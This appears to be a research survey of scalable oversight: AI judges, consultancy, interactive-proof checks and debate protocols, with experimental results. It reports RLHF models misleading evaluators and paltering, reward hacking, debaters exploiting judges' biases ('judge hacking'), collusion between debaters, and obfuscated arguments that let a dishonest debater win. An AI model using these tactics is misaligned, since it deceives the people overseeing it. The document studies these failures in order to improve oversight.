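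The result is now in dispute. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, reviewed the code and concluded that major bugs had made the training setup unrealistic and highly prone to reward hacking, in which a model earns reward without doing what its developers intended. They fixed the problems in one experiment, reran it, and found no evidence for the original claim. This doesn't settle the other experiments, but the percentages in the table shouldn't be taken as estimates of what ordinary RLHF does.

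Training on approval gives a model an incentive to produce whatever wins approval. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found a similar pattern in a different setting. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's responses got the evaluator's top rating, which the paper reports as a 48% increase. On the Marketplace benchmark, the trained model also produced more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with true statements). Paltering is especially hard to catch by checking citations, because each statement is true.

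### Judges who do their own research

A judge that can't rely on the model's explanation can check the answer itself. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works when the judge has already seen the model's answer.

The main experiment had 106 freelancers in Britain each answer 48 two-option questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. Participants gave a starting probability for each option and then read an answer from GPT-4, knowing that the model was right most of the time but not always. It was right on 75% of the questions. They then revised their probabilities, spent about 20 minutes researching the question online without AI, and gave final ones. Half of them also received six suggestions from GPT-4 about what to look into.

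The suggestions didn't help. Participants who had them were right 73% of the time and the others 74%, a difference well within chance. Neither group beat the 75% they would have scored by agreeing with GPT-4 every time. Part of the trouble was the quality of the suggestions. Experts thought that only 39% of the suggestions for the twelve questions GPT-4 got wrong were likely to steer a non-expert towards the right answer.

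Participants also became more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research, even when it was wrong. One explained, "I saw no reasoning that pointed to Option B being the correct answer." A small increase in confidence is reasonable when research finds no error. Suppose a judge thinks an answer is 75% likely to be right, and that research would expose a wrong answer one time in five and never count against a right one. A judge who finds nothing should raise its estimate to about 79%. But a judge who finds the error should drop to zero, so the average estimate over many wrong answers should fall from 75% to 63%. A judge that weighs its findings correctly can't, on average, grow more confident in wrong answers. These participants did, so they were probably treating a failed search as stronger evidence than it was. With only twelve wrong answers, though, some of the effect could come from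 errors that were unusually hard to find.

An earlier experiment had found that people who talked to a model did better than either people or models alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed its data and suspect that people answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. This would explain why, on questions of factual knowledge, people exchanged fewer messages with the model when they ended up right (4.5 on average) than when they ended up wrong (5.6), and did best when they sent none. The imaginary judge who recalled 30% of the facts and accepted everything else used the same strategy, which has the same weakness here.

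Recchia and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment in which 192 people discussed questions with a model before answering. The model alone scored 75%, and people who talked to it scored 69%. People who first read the model's arguments for both answers scored 73%, which was not significantly different from the model's score. In a longer version of the paper, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) add that reading both arguments made people more accurate when the model was wrong, which is some encouragement for debate.

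### Accounts of how the work was done

AI systems now often give an answer with a written account of the steps they took, such as "checked the budget requirement against the reviews". Contrary to what one might expect, *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that such accounts did not lull AI judges into accepting bad work.

Chen and colleagues wrote 19 tasks using real restaurant reviews. In one, a user wants a cheap French restaurant in Nashville with good food and service. The judge sees the candidates, seven review excerpts and a recommendation, which either meets every requirement or fails exactly one. In this task, the wrong recommendation is over budget, and one excerpt complains of an "$80 substandard meal for two". They varied the explanation given with the recommendation, from none to a detailed walkthrough with a claim to have double-checked the requirement that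 the recommendation failed. Five models judged every version three times, giving 4,551 usable verdicts.

| Account shown to the judge | Wrong recommendations rejected | Right recommendations rejected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 39% | 80% |
| Short summary | 99% | 50% | 75% |
| Detailed walkthrough | 100% | 60% | 70% |
| Walkthrough with extra verification claim | 100% | 60% | 70% |

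The judges caught almost every error whatever the account claimed, but longer accounts made them reject more correct work. Signal detection theory separates a judge's ability to tell good work from bad from its readiness to reject. Let *H* be the share of wrong recommendations the judge rejects, *F* the share of right ones it rejects, and *z* the function that turns a share into a position on the normal curve. The judge's ability to tell good work from bad is *d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*), and its threshold is *c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)], where a lower *c* means it rejects more readily. When judges went from seeing no account to seeing the most elaborate one, *d*′ hardly changed (2.42 to 2.68) while *c* fell from −0.94 to −1.58, so they told good work from bad about as well as before but rejected more of both.

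A template produced the accounts, so right and wrong recommendations came with the same sort of account. The accounts gave the judge no information about whether a recommendation was right, and an ideal judge would have ignored them. Two of the judges, both versions of Claude Opus, nearly ignored them. The worst affected, Qwen3-Next-80B, went from rejecting 58% of correct recommendations to rejecting 96%, and was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right.

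The results in the table come from tests in which the excerpts didn't name the restaurant they described. About 60% of the judges' stated reasons for rejecting good work were that they couldn't tell which restaurant an excerpt was about. Adding the name eliminated that complaint and cut false rejections by 21 to 32 points for the three most affected judges. This simple fix would apply to any system that passes citations to a judge. But longer accounts still made those three judges reject more.

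These judges always had the evidence that exposed the error, so the experiment doesn't show how judges would do without it. Chen and colleagues say that hidden errors remain to be tested. If the review of the $80 meal had been missing, the claim to have checked the budget might well have been more persuasive. The extra suspicion may also be worth having when errors are serious. Chen and colleagues calculate that a detailed account is worthwhile once a missed error is about fifteen times as bad as a false alarm, and missing a fatal prescription would easily be that bad.

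### Questioning the model with a guarantee

Zhang and colleagues ask what a judge would need in order to get a guarantee from a consultancy. They borrow from interactive proofs, a part of computer science in which a weak verifier questions a powerful prover that it doesn't trust. The judge keeps a running total of evidence that starts at 1. A failed check ends the review with a rejection. Each check that the claim passes multiplies the total by 1/*q̄*, where

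*q̄* = 1 − *c*(1 − *q*)

Here *q* is the largest chance that a false claim passes the check when the judge carries it out correctly, and *c* (not the threshold from signal detection) is the smallest chance that the judge carries it out correctly. The judge accepts once the total reaches 1/δ. If the claim is false, the probability that the judge ever accepts it is at most δ, however the model answers. This is because a false claim passes too rarely for the multiplication to raise its total on average.

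One example in the paper is a claim that two large matrices *A* and *B* multiply to give *C*. Instead of redoing the multiplication, the judge picks a random column *r* of zeros and ones, multiplies it by *B* and then by *A*, and compares the result with *C* times *r*. If *C* is wrong, the two sides differ at least half the time, so *q* is ½. With δ set at 5%, five passed checks are enough. Under the paper's assumptions about human effort and error, the judge would accept a false claim at most 3.3% of the time and a true one at least 91% of the time. Multiplying the matrices out in full with the same effort guarantees only a false-acceptance rate below 6.2%, because people make slips in long calculations. If the full multiplication were half as taxing as the paper assumes, it would meet the target too.

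The conditions for the guarantee are strict:

- The claim has a definite truth value and stays fixed. If the model revises its answer, the review starts again.
- The limit on false passes holds for every check that counts as evidence, whatever the model has said so far.
- The judge carries out each check correctly with at least a known probability, even if the model presents its answers in a confusing way.

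Reliably accepting true claims also requires that the model answer adequately with a known probability and that enough checks fit within the judge's patience. For example, if the judge checks a conference schedule with 100 requirements by testing one at random each time, and makes no slip in 90% of checks, it needs more than 300 passed checks to reach the 5% level. Over that many checks, a slip is almost certain, so the theory can't promise that the judge will ever accept a correct schedule.

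For a judge who lacks facts, the hard condition to meet is the limit on how often wrong answers pass. Fixed records provide this limit for the schedule, and algebra provides it for the matrices. A question like "why weekly?" has no such limit, because the model can always produce a reason. Zhang and colleagues let the judge ask questions like this, but the answers don't add to the evidence.

Nobody has yet tried the protocol on people. Zhang and colleagues report simulations with looser rules, in which one language model defends its answer and another accepts, rejects or challenges it. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 198 graduate-level science questions from GPQA Diamond. Haiku accepted 67% of Sonnet's correct first answers without change, and 15% of its wrong ones. When the researchers gave Sonnet the right answer and told it to defend a wrong one, Haiku accepted the wrong answer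 in 6% of runs, or 9% when Sonnet was also told that the judge was a smaller model. Sonnet's honest mistakes may have been harder to catch than its deliberate ones, perhaps because they came on questions where the wrong answer was more tempting, but there were only 47 honest mistakes.

The pattern did not hold on 513 harder questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set written by specialists. Haiku accepted 25% of Sonnet's correct first answers and 32% of its wrong ones, so its approval was no evidence that an answer was right. A stronger judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, did better at judging GPT-5.5, accepting 73% of correct first answers and 37% of wrong ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Haiku may have lacked the knowledge or tools to check difficult claims, and challenged only the ones it partly understood.

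## Why debate might help a judge who lacks the facts

A model that argues for its own answer has no reason to mention facts that count against it. Debate adds a second strong model that wins by pointing them out. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed using debate to train models whose work is too hard for a person to judge directly.

Two models receive a question, and each gives an answer. They take turns making short statements up to a limit, and then a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The debate is zero-sum, and both models are trained to win. They can be copies with the same parameters. They may give the same answer, since nobody assigns either of them a false answer to defend. After training, the model can answer without a debate.

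In one of the paper's examples, someone asks where to go on vacation. One model, Alice, suggests Alaska, and the other, Bob, suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Each reply gives the judge a fact that the judge may not have thought of and the other model had no reason to mention.

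The debate proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, honesty is the winning strategy, and two well-trained models should both end up telling the truth. Irving and colleagues say the claim has to be tested in each setting.

### What a judge can decide in theory

Part of the case for debate comes from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory needed to solve them. Here the judge is modeled as an algorithm *H* that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as the square.

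Working alone, the judge can only answer questions it can solve. If Alice supplies a solution *x*, the judge can also settle questions whose solutions it can check, like a sudoku. If Bob can then reply with an objection *y*, the judge can settle questions of the form "is there an *x* that survives every *y*?":

∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*)

Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every". Irving and colleagues prove that if the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, then for any problem in a class called PSPACE there is a polynomial-time judge with which perfectly played debates always give the right answer. PSPACE contains every yes-or-no problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it needs exponential time.

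Suppose Alice and Bob debate how many primes there are below 100. There are 25, but Alice says 26. The judge asks her to split the count, and she says there are 15 below 50 and 11 from 50 to 99. Her total is wrong and the parts must add up to it, so at least one part is wrong too. Bob disputes the second. Alice splits it into 6 and 5, and Bob disputes the 5 she claims between 75 and 99. After six splits, Alice has to claim that 91 is prime. The judge finds that 91 = 7 × 13, and Bob wins. The judge only had to add a few small numbers and check whether one number was prime, without counting the primes. Doubling the range would add only one more split.

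The theorem assumes that the judge makes no mistakes in its checks and that the debaters always find the best move, however much computation that takes. It also assumes that the question and the debaters' statements contain everything the judge needs. The definition of a prime determines how many primes are below 100, so a judge who doesn't know that number is compute-limited. Adam Kalai's birthday can't be worked out from definitions, and the theorem gives no reason to think a debate could establish it. Irving and colleagues call the complexity result only an analogy, and point out that two models can't usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if nobody ever reveals the coin.

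### A factual debate down to its last step

Suppose a woman takes 10 mg of methotrexate per dose, in tablets of 2.5 mg, and a pharmacy asks how many tablets she needs for four weeks. Alice says 112 and Bob says 16. Alice's answer rests on a tree of smaller claims:

- She needs 112 tablets.
  - Each dose takes four tablets, because 4 × 2.5 = 10.
  - She needs 28 doses.
    - Four weeks contain 28 days.
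    - She takes a dose every day.
  - 28 doses of four tablets make 112 tablets.

Bob accepts the first and last of the three main branches and disputes the middle one, the claim of 28 doses. Within that branch, he accepts that four weeks contain 28 days but disputes that she takes a dose every day. The debate has followed one path through the tree, so the judge can ignore the rest and only has to decide whether she takes a dose daily or weekly.

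If Alice had instead accepted the weekly interval and said that four doses of four tablets make 20, the debate would have ended with the question of whether 4 × 4 is 20, which any judge could answer without knowing what methotrexate is.

The judge can't calculate the dosing interval, but could check the package leaflet, look at the pharmacy's record of how many tablets the woman usually collects, or remember how people take the drug. Without any of these, the judge has just the models' conflicting claims. Asking the models for reasons only adds another dispute for the judge to settle, about how long the drug stays in the body.

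Debate can still help a judge a lot if the judge can look up facts. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a debate about a large change to a program. The critic claims that one function returns a wrong value. The argument narrows to a single call to a library, then to the library's documentation, and finally to whether the company runs the version that the documentation describes. The judge can check the version number quickly without understanding the rest of the code. The debate reduces a long review to one fact, but the judge still has to get that fact from the company's computers. Some experiments in which debate has beaten consultancy have a similar structure. In these, according to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), the debaters can show the judge evidence from a passage that is otherwise hidden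 from it.

### What the second debater adds

Even if Alice and Bob are copies of one model and know the same things, Bob can help the judge because he has a reason to reveal what Alice would leave out. If she cites the one favourable trial of a useless drug, he can name the nine unfavourable ones, and the judge can look them up.

Bob's concessions also help the judge. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate over a proof thousands of pages long, in a field the judge has never studied. If both models accept three statements about objects the judge has never heard of, and Alice denies a fourth that plainly follows from them, the judge can rule against her. The judge treats the three statements as true because Bob or Alice would have gained by refuting a false one.

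That reasoning fails when both models believe the same falsehood. If their training text said that people take methotrexate daily, both will answer 112, and the judge will hear no objection. If the strong model that gets 80 of 100 questions right shares 12 of its 20 mistakes with its opponent, even a perfect judge of the debates would catch at most 8 errors and reach 88% accuracy. A judge who took the models' agreement as independent confirmation would become more confident in the other 12 wrong answers.

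Debate between copies is therefore better suited to catching lies than ignorance. If Alice knows the right interval but gives a wrong one, Bob knows the right one too. Irving and colleagues also suggest giving each debater access to the other's internal activations, which would make deliberate lies trivial to discover, though perhaps still hard to refute. They warn against rewarding both models for seeming honest, because without a prior definition of honesty, the two could collude on statements that sound consistent but are false.

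When the judge has no source to consult, a second model can even remove information. If Bob earns a reward for defeating right answers as well as wrong ones, he will object to both. If his objections are equally convincing in both cases, the judge still knows only that Alice is right 80% of the time.

### Flaws that neither debater can find

Bob wins the prime-counting debate because he knows which half of Alice's count is wrong. In 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* that honest debaters often lack this kind of knowledge. In their debates on physics questions, with human debaters and judges, a dishonest debater could build an argument that both sides knew was wrong somewhere, but neither could find the mistake. They call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

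The simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a number hundreds of digits long whose factors nobody knows. A fast test shows that it has factors without revealing them. Alice claims that it has none. She picks some number *X* and says that no prime factor lies below *X* and none lies above it. Bob knows that at least one of these statements is false, but he can't say which without information about the factors that nobody can work out. If he offers a proof that the fast test is reliable, Alice can reply that one of his steps is wrong but she can't tell which. The judge then sees two complicated arguments, and each debater says that the other's contains an error they can't locate.

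Barnes and Christiano doubt that this particular trick would work, since Bob might persuade the judge that factoring is much harder than checking his proof. The arguments in their physics debates were harder to tell apart from honest ones. To build one, a debater asserts many sub-claims, each of which would probably be true if the answer were right and would have about an even chance of being true if it were wrong. Some of the sub-claims will be false, though the debater doesn't need to know which, and together they can support a false answer.

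Checking steps at random is unlikely to find a flaw in a long argument. If one step in a 10,000-step argument is wrong, a judge who checks 100 steps has a 1% chance of finding it. Honest arguments can be just as long. Barnes and Christiano expanded less than half of the tree of claims for two honest physics arguments and already had about 30 claims in each. The judge often needed to be at least 99% sure of a claim at the bottom of the tree to favour the honest side. If an argument depends on 30 independent claims and each is 99% certain, the whole argument is about 74% certain.

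One explanation for the limits of debate is that it checks knowledge gained by reasoning through steps, but not knowledge gained by learning from many examples. An experienced doctor may be rightly confident that a patient is seriously ill without being able to write out an argument that a layperson could check line by line. A strong model may hold much of its knowledge in this form, which makes the problem serious for a judge who lacks the facts.

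### Writing out the whole argument

One approach is to require the debaters to write out the full argument. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives protocols in which one debater, Alice, sets out every step of her reasoning and the other, Bob, can point to a wrong step. The honest debater never needs much more computation than solving the problem takes, even against an opponent with unlimited computation. The number of human judgements stays constant however long the argument is. For a contract hundreds of pages long, a person might judge only a few sentences.

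The theory models human judgement as an oracle, a black box that returns an answer to any question. During training, the debaters use what they have learned to predict how a person would answer, and the judge asks a real person. The oracle can also stand for other sources of outside information, such as search results, camera images or the output of another program. The theory therefore allows for facts that the judge lacks, but it puts them in the oracle and takes the oracle's answers as the standard of correctness. Debate lets the judge look up one disputed entry instead of hundreds if the oracle is a reliable drug reference, but if the oracle is a person who guesses that the drug is taken daily, the protocol will treat that guess as correct.

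The oracle is also a reason to have a second debater. Interactive proofs normally use one prover, and the main theorems about their power fail when the computation depends on an oracle. Competition between two provers makes efficient checking possible again. A second prover may not always be necessary, though, because *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) extends single-prover protocols to computations that consult an oracle.

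The drawback is the length of the written argument. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that a computation that is short for an AI model can become so long in a form people can judge that the model couldn't produce it. Researchers therefore wanted debaters to expand only the disputed branch, as in the tablet example, but doing so brings back the obfuscated arguments problem.

### Letting the critic be unsure

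The 2025 paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues describes prover–estimator debate, in which Bob no longer has to find the flaw. Alice splits her claim into sub-claims, and Bob gives a probability for each. Alice then picks a sub-claim whose probability she thinks is wrong, says whether it is too high or too low, and splits that sub-claim in turn. In the last round, human judgement decides whether the remaining claim is true. Alice gains in proportion to the size of Bob's errors, but only when she is right about their direction.

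Suppose Alice splits a false claim into ten sub-claims, one of which is false, and neither model can tell which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. Alice will pick a true one nine times in ten, and Bob's estimate for it will be off by only 10 percentage points. If she obfuscates again, his estimate in the next round will be off by about one point. She gains almost nothing from an argument whose flaw she can't find herself. Bob needs only modestly more computation than Alice to find probabilities that she can't tell from the truth.

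The protocol makes it harder to win with an honest argument, because Bob can also cast doubt on many true sub-claims at once. For Alice to win when she is right, her argument has to be stable, meaning that small doubts about its parts create only small doubts about the whole. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each part is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε, so a smaller ρ means a more stable argument.

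Suppose two-thirds of the published studies on a drug found that it works. A sixth of all the studies, or a quarter of the favourable ones, would have to be flawed to overturn that majority, so ρ is 4. A proof of 1,000 steps that must all be right is much more fragile. If each step has a 0.1% chance of being wrong and no two errors occur together, the proof is certain to contain an error, so ρ is 1,000. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters might supply Lean proofs for mathematical claims and reserve this protocol for claims that rest on many pieces of imperfect evidence.

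If Alice has only an unstable argument for a true claim, she loses, so the protocol errs towards rejecting true claims rather than accepting false ones. The guarantee for true claims also requires an honest Alice who knows the answer to every sub-claim she might have to defend. Even then, the result concerns average rewards in training, so the judge can still get individual debates wrong. An earlier version of the paper defined stability in a way that made its main theorem wrong, and a July 2026 revision corrected the error.

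Stable arguments suit a judge who lacks facts, because no single fact decides the outcome. In the drug example, the judge could be wrong about several studies and still reach the right conclusion. Methotrexate's dosing interval is a single fact, so one error could lead the judge to the wrong answer unless the debaters can point to several independent sources.

### How little the judge has to read

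*Doubly-Efficient Debate* limits how often the judge consults a human. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) ask how much of the debate and the question the judge has to read. They define debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits (yes-or-no symbols) that a judge must inspect to be sure of the right verdict.

The judge needs to read very few bits. Alice writes down the result of every elementary operation in a computation, and Bob points to one that he says is wrong. The judge reads Bob's pointer, the result of that operation and its two inputs. This takes log₂ *s* + 3 bits for a computation with *s* operations, or about 33 bits for a billion operations. The paper proves that for essentially every problem debate can decide efficiently, the judge needs to read only a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the question's length.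 The judge can't do much better, because any problem whose answer depends on all *n* bits of the question requires reading at least log₂ *n* bits. Letting the judge choose at random what to read doesn't help in the cases that matter most. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) continues this search for protocols that put few questions to human judgement.

These results assume all-powerful debaters, so they don't address the difficulty that Barnes and Christiano found. They also assume that the bits the judge reads from the question are correct. If the question included a complete and accurate table of dosing intervals, the judge could settle the methotrexate debate by reading one entry. Debate can greatly reduce the number of facts a judge has to look up, but not to zero when the answer depends on them.

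### Learning from a judge who makes mistakes

In all of these protocols, the debaters know or can predict how the judge will rule, but in training they have to learn this from the verdicts. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) study that process in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*. They think an AI model's advantage over people is likely to come less from computation than from having learned facts that people haven't, which is a reason to doubt that complexity theory alone describes the problem.

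In their model, questions arrive one at a time. Alice proposes an answer, she and Bob debate it, and both see only the judge's verdict, never the true answer. The standard rule scores Bob by how often he wins. Lechner and colleagues show that this rule can fail badly. Some answers are irrefutable, so in the worst case Bob loses every round whatever he says. If he prepares only for that case, he has no reason to prefer a good objection to a useless one. In a small constructed example, there is a one in four chance that Alice starts with a false answer, Bob never challenges it effectively, and she repeats it forever. Scoring Bob only on the losses he could have avoided fixes that example, reducing the expected number of false answers to at most 1.5.

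Even then, debaters who compete can learn the judge's standards less well than debaters who cooperate. In another constructed case, debaters who each minimise their own avoidable losses give a false answer in half of the rounds in the worst case, while two debaters who work together to discover the judge's standards make at most one mistake. This result depends on the cooperating debaters wanting the right answer. A developer often can't assume that, so the result doesn't show that cooperation is safer.

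The result about wrong verdicts matters most for a judge who lacks facts. In ordinary learning from labelled examples, *k* wrong labels lead a good learner to make roughly *k* mistakes plus a smaller term. In debate, *k* wrong verdicts can lead to a multiple of *k* mistakes, and the multiple grows with how hard the judge's standards are to learn. In one example, if every verdict is right, the debaters make fewer than nine mistakes on average, however long training lasts. If the judge rules wrongly in an average of 1,000 rounds, any strategy leads to at least 1,500 mistakes on average. A judge that is wrong in a small share of debates could therefore train a model that is wrong more often than the judge.

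A judge's errors are more dangerous when they follow a pattern, because a debater can learn the pattern. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) calls this judge hacking, a term it credits to Voudouris and colleagues (2026), and warns that advanced systems may learn to exploit people's prior beliefs and biases. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) predicts that debate training will eventually lead to judge hacking unless developers restrict what the debaters can do.

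A judge who picks the wrong side at random 30% of the time still rewards the honest debater more often than the liar on every kind of question. A judge who knows only that 90% of tablets are taken daily is right more often overall, but will side with "daily" for every weekly drug unless Bob can show otherwise. Training would then teach both debaters to say "daily" for weekly drugs, where that answer is dangerous. Bob may have exposed the error, but as *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) notes, that helps only if the judge recognises it.

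Irving and colleagues foresaw part of this problem and suggested a majority vote among several judges as one remedy. If nine judges each err independently 30% of the time, the majority is wrong only about 10% of the time. But nine judges who believe that arthritis tablets are taken daily will all vote for the wrong dose, and adding judges won't help until one of them checks the leaflet.

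## What debate experiments show

Debate experiments differ mainly in what the judge is missing. In the first ones that worked, it was a document.

### A story the judge couldn't read

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used human debaters as stand-ins for future AI systems. They debated difficult reading-comprehension questions from the QuALITY dataset, on science-fiction stories about 28,000 characters long. The judge saw the question and two answers, one of them correct, but not the story. General knowledge was almost no help because the stories were fiction. In 91% of debates, the judge started out between 45% and 55% confident in each answer.

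Two debaters who could read the story each defended a different answer. They could write up to 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of quotations. The software highlighted exact quotations, so the judge knew those words were in the story. After each round, the judge gave a probability for each answer and decided whether to continue. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, a single expert defended a randomly chosen answer and had twice the space per turn. The 19 participants, 12 of them from New York University's debate team, served as both debaters and judges.

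Judges were right in 84% of the 154 debates and 74% of the 96 consultancies (p = 0.04). Some questions were ambiguous or had faulty answer keys, so Michael and colleagues put the best achievable score at about 92.5%. With debate, judges therefore got about four-fifths of the way from guessing to that score, although they saw only 3.5% of the story's text on average.

The researchers also scored each judge with a formula that rewards honest probabilities:

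*S* = log₂ *p* − 0.05*t*

Here *p* is the judge's final probability for the right answer, and *t* is the number of extra rounds the judge requested. A judge who answers "50%" and stops at once scores −1. The average score was −0.89 in debates and −1.24 in consultancies. A typical judge in a consultancy would have scored higher by answering "50%" at the start, because each extra round lowered the score by 0.05 and raised log₂ *p* by only about 0.01 on average.

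Verified quotations gave the judges evidence that neither debater could make up. Without them, a judge who can't read the story has only two conflicting accounts of it, and a dishonest debater can invent passages to support their argument. But quotations alone don't explain why debate did better, since consultants had them too and quoted more text per round (402 characters, compared with 362 for the two debaters together).

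Debate and consultancy differed in who chose the quotations. A consultant defending the wrong answer could leave out the passage that refuted it, and the judge had no way to know it existed. Such omissions contributed to 52% of the wrong verdicts in consultancies. In a debate, the opponent could quote the missing passage. If the opponent didn't challenge a claim, that was also some evidence for it, which may be why debaters needed fewer quotations than consultants.

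Of the roughly two dozen wrong verdicts in debates, 46% involved an honest debater who failed to use important evidence. In 25%, the judge stopped after a single round, before either side could answer the other. More skilled debaters and more patient judges might avoid many of these errors, though a more skilled dishonest debater would also be harder to beat.

When Michael and colleagues used GPT-4 as the expert, debate had no advantage over consultancy, with judges right 78% of the time in debates and 80% in consultancies. GPT-4 was a poor debater, and 35% of the material it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3% for people. It was also bad at deceiving judges, who were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant defended the wrong answer and 74% when it defended the right one. Dishonest human consultants fooled judges 40% of the time. A consultancy can therefore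 look safe only because the model isn't yet good at deceiving people.

Khan and colleagues (2024) got better results from language models in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, again with QuALITY stories that only the debaters could read. Weaker models answered 76% of the questions correctly after reading debates, compared with 48% without them, and people answered 88% correctly, compared with 60%. Selecting for more persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate.

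Debate's advantage on QuALITY shrinks when the judge can also read the passage. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, this suggests that some of the benefit comes from the debaters finding the relevant evidence. That helps a judge who has no time to read a long file, but only if the answer can be found in the file.

The judge also has to use its checks well. In an informal test with invented countries, a 70-billion-parameter Llama judge sided with the dishonest debater in 1.9% of debates without checks, but in about 9% when it could check one or two claims with a model that had read the background text. Often it checked a broadly true claim by the honest debater, received a "no" because of a detail in the wording, and decided against the right answer.

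### Problems the judge could see but not solve

A judge of a program or proof can usually see all of it but lacks the ability to find the mistake. Kenton and colleagues (2024) tested debate in this situation and in one where the judge lacked information. When the judge could not see a passage that the debaters could read, debate beat letting the judge answer alone. In mathematics, coding and logic, where the judge had all the information, the results were mixed. Debate beat consultancy on all the tasks when the consultant had to defend a randomly assigned answer, but this is a weak baseline because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time.

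*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (May 2026) describes a harder test in which no model has to defend an answer it rejects. A strong model proposes a solution to a problem. The same model then acts as critic, saying whether it agrees with the solution and why. A weaker model from the same developer judges whether the solution is correct. The baseline is open consultancy, which has no critic.

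The problems were 976 programming-contest tasks and the 120 puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver has to infer the rule that turns one coloured grid into another from a few examples. The judges were sometimes much weaker than the models they judged. Gemini 3 Flash could solve 12.5% of the puzzles on its own, but it judged solutions by Gemini 3.1 Pro, which could solve 62.5%.

The researchers measured verdicts by macro-F1, because a judge that approves everything can have respectable accuracy. F1 is calculated separately for the verdicts "correct" and "incorrect":

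F1 = 2*TP* / (2*TP* + *FP* + *FN*)

For each verdict, *TP* is the number of solutions the judge rightly gave that verdict, *FP* is the number it wrongly gave that verdict, and *FN* is the number that should have received that verdict but got the other one. Macro-F1 is the average of the two verdicts' F1 scores. Suppose 61% of the solutions are right, as for Claude Opus 4.6 on the puzzles, and the judge approves every solution. Its accuracy is 61%, but its macro-F1 is only 0.38, because its F1 is 0.76 for "correct" and 0 for "incorrect".

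Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, later added olympiad-style maths problems. The table shows the judges' macro-F1, multiplied by 100, when they saw the solution alone, the solution with the proposer's defence of it (consultancy), the solution with a critique, or a full debate with rebuttals.

| Task | Strong model / judge | Solution alone | Consultancy | Solution and critique | Full debate |
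|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 71.9 | 76.6 | 89.6 | 90.6 |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 62.1 | 61.5 | 76.1 | 77.3 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 66.1 | 69.2 | 84.6 | 83.3 |
| Code | GPT-OSS-120B / 20B | 78.9 | 77.7 | 77.3 | 79.1 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 72.9 | 74.1 | 75.2 | 73.9 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 64.1 | 53.5 | 70.9 | 69.0 |
| Maths | GPT-OSS-120B / 20B | 75.0 | 68.2 | 72.7 | 74.6 |
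| Maths | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 62.5 | 54.1 | 62.5 | 57.5 |

On code and puzzles, debate beat consultancy by 14 to 16 points in three of the five pairings and made no difference in the other two. With a simpler judge prompt, consultancy did better, and debate's advantage for the larger Qwen pair on code fell to 7.3 points. Most of the benefit came from judges rejecting wrong solutions they would otherwise have approved. In training, this is the more valuable kind of correction, because approving a wrong answer rewards the model for it.

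Elasky and colleagues report that debate helped in five of the eight pairings when maths is included. The maths results look weaker when compared with a judge who sees only the solution. All three maths judges did 7 to 11 points worse after reading the proposer's defence, so much of debate's lead over consultancy came from consultancy making the judges worse. Only the larger Qwen pair clearly did better than with the solution alone, by 5 points with a full debate and 7 with a critique. The solution-only comparison is the better one for a developer who can withhold the defence from the judge.

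A commenter on the post who had worked on earlier debate experiments objected that macro-F1 might make debate look better than it was, because it favours judges who give both verdicts equally often. Elasky and colleagues replied that ordinary accuracy rose by 2.5 to 10.9 percentage points in the five successful pairings, and that they found the same pattern with a measure on which any judge who guesses scores zero. The commenter also objected that a critic who is free to agree isn't really an opponent, and the researchers accepted that this form of debate is not adversarial.

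### Checking the critic or trusting it

One distinguishing feature of the pairings where debate helped on code and puzzles was that the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. In the two pairings where debate failed, the critic was only 0.7 points better than the judge (the smaller Qwen pair) or slightly worse (GPT-OSS), so it had nothing useful to pass on. In every pairing, the critic was better at checking solutions than at solving the problems, so that advantage doesn't explain why debate helped in some pairings and not others.

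Second, the judge had to check the critic's objection rather than take it on trust. For example, a critic might give an input on which a program fails, or show that a proposed rule gives the wrong grid for one of the puzzle's examples. Any judge that can trace the program or apply the rule can test these claims itself.

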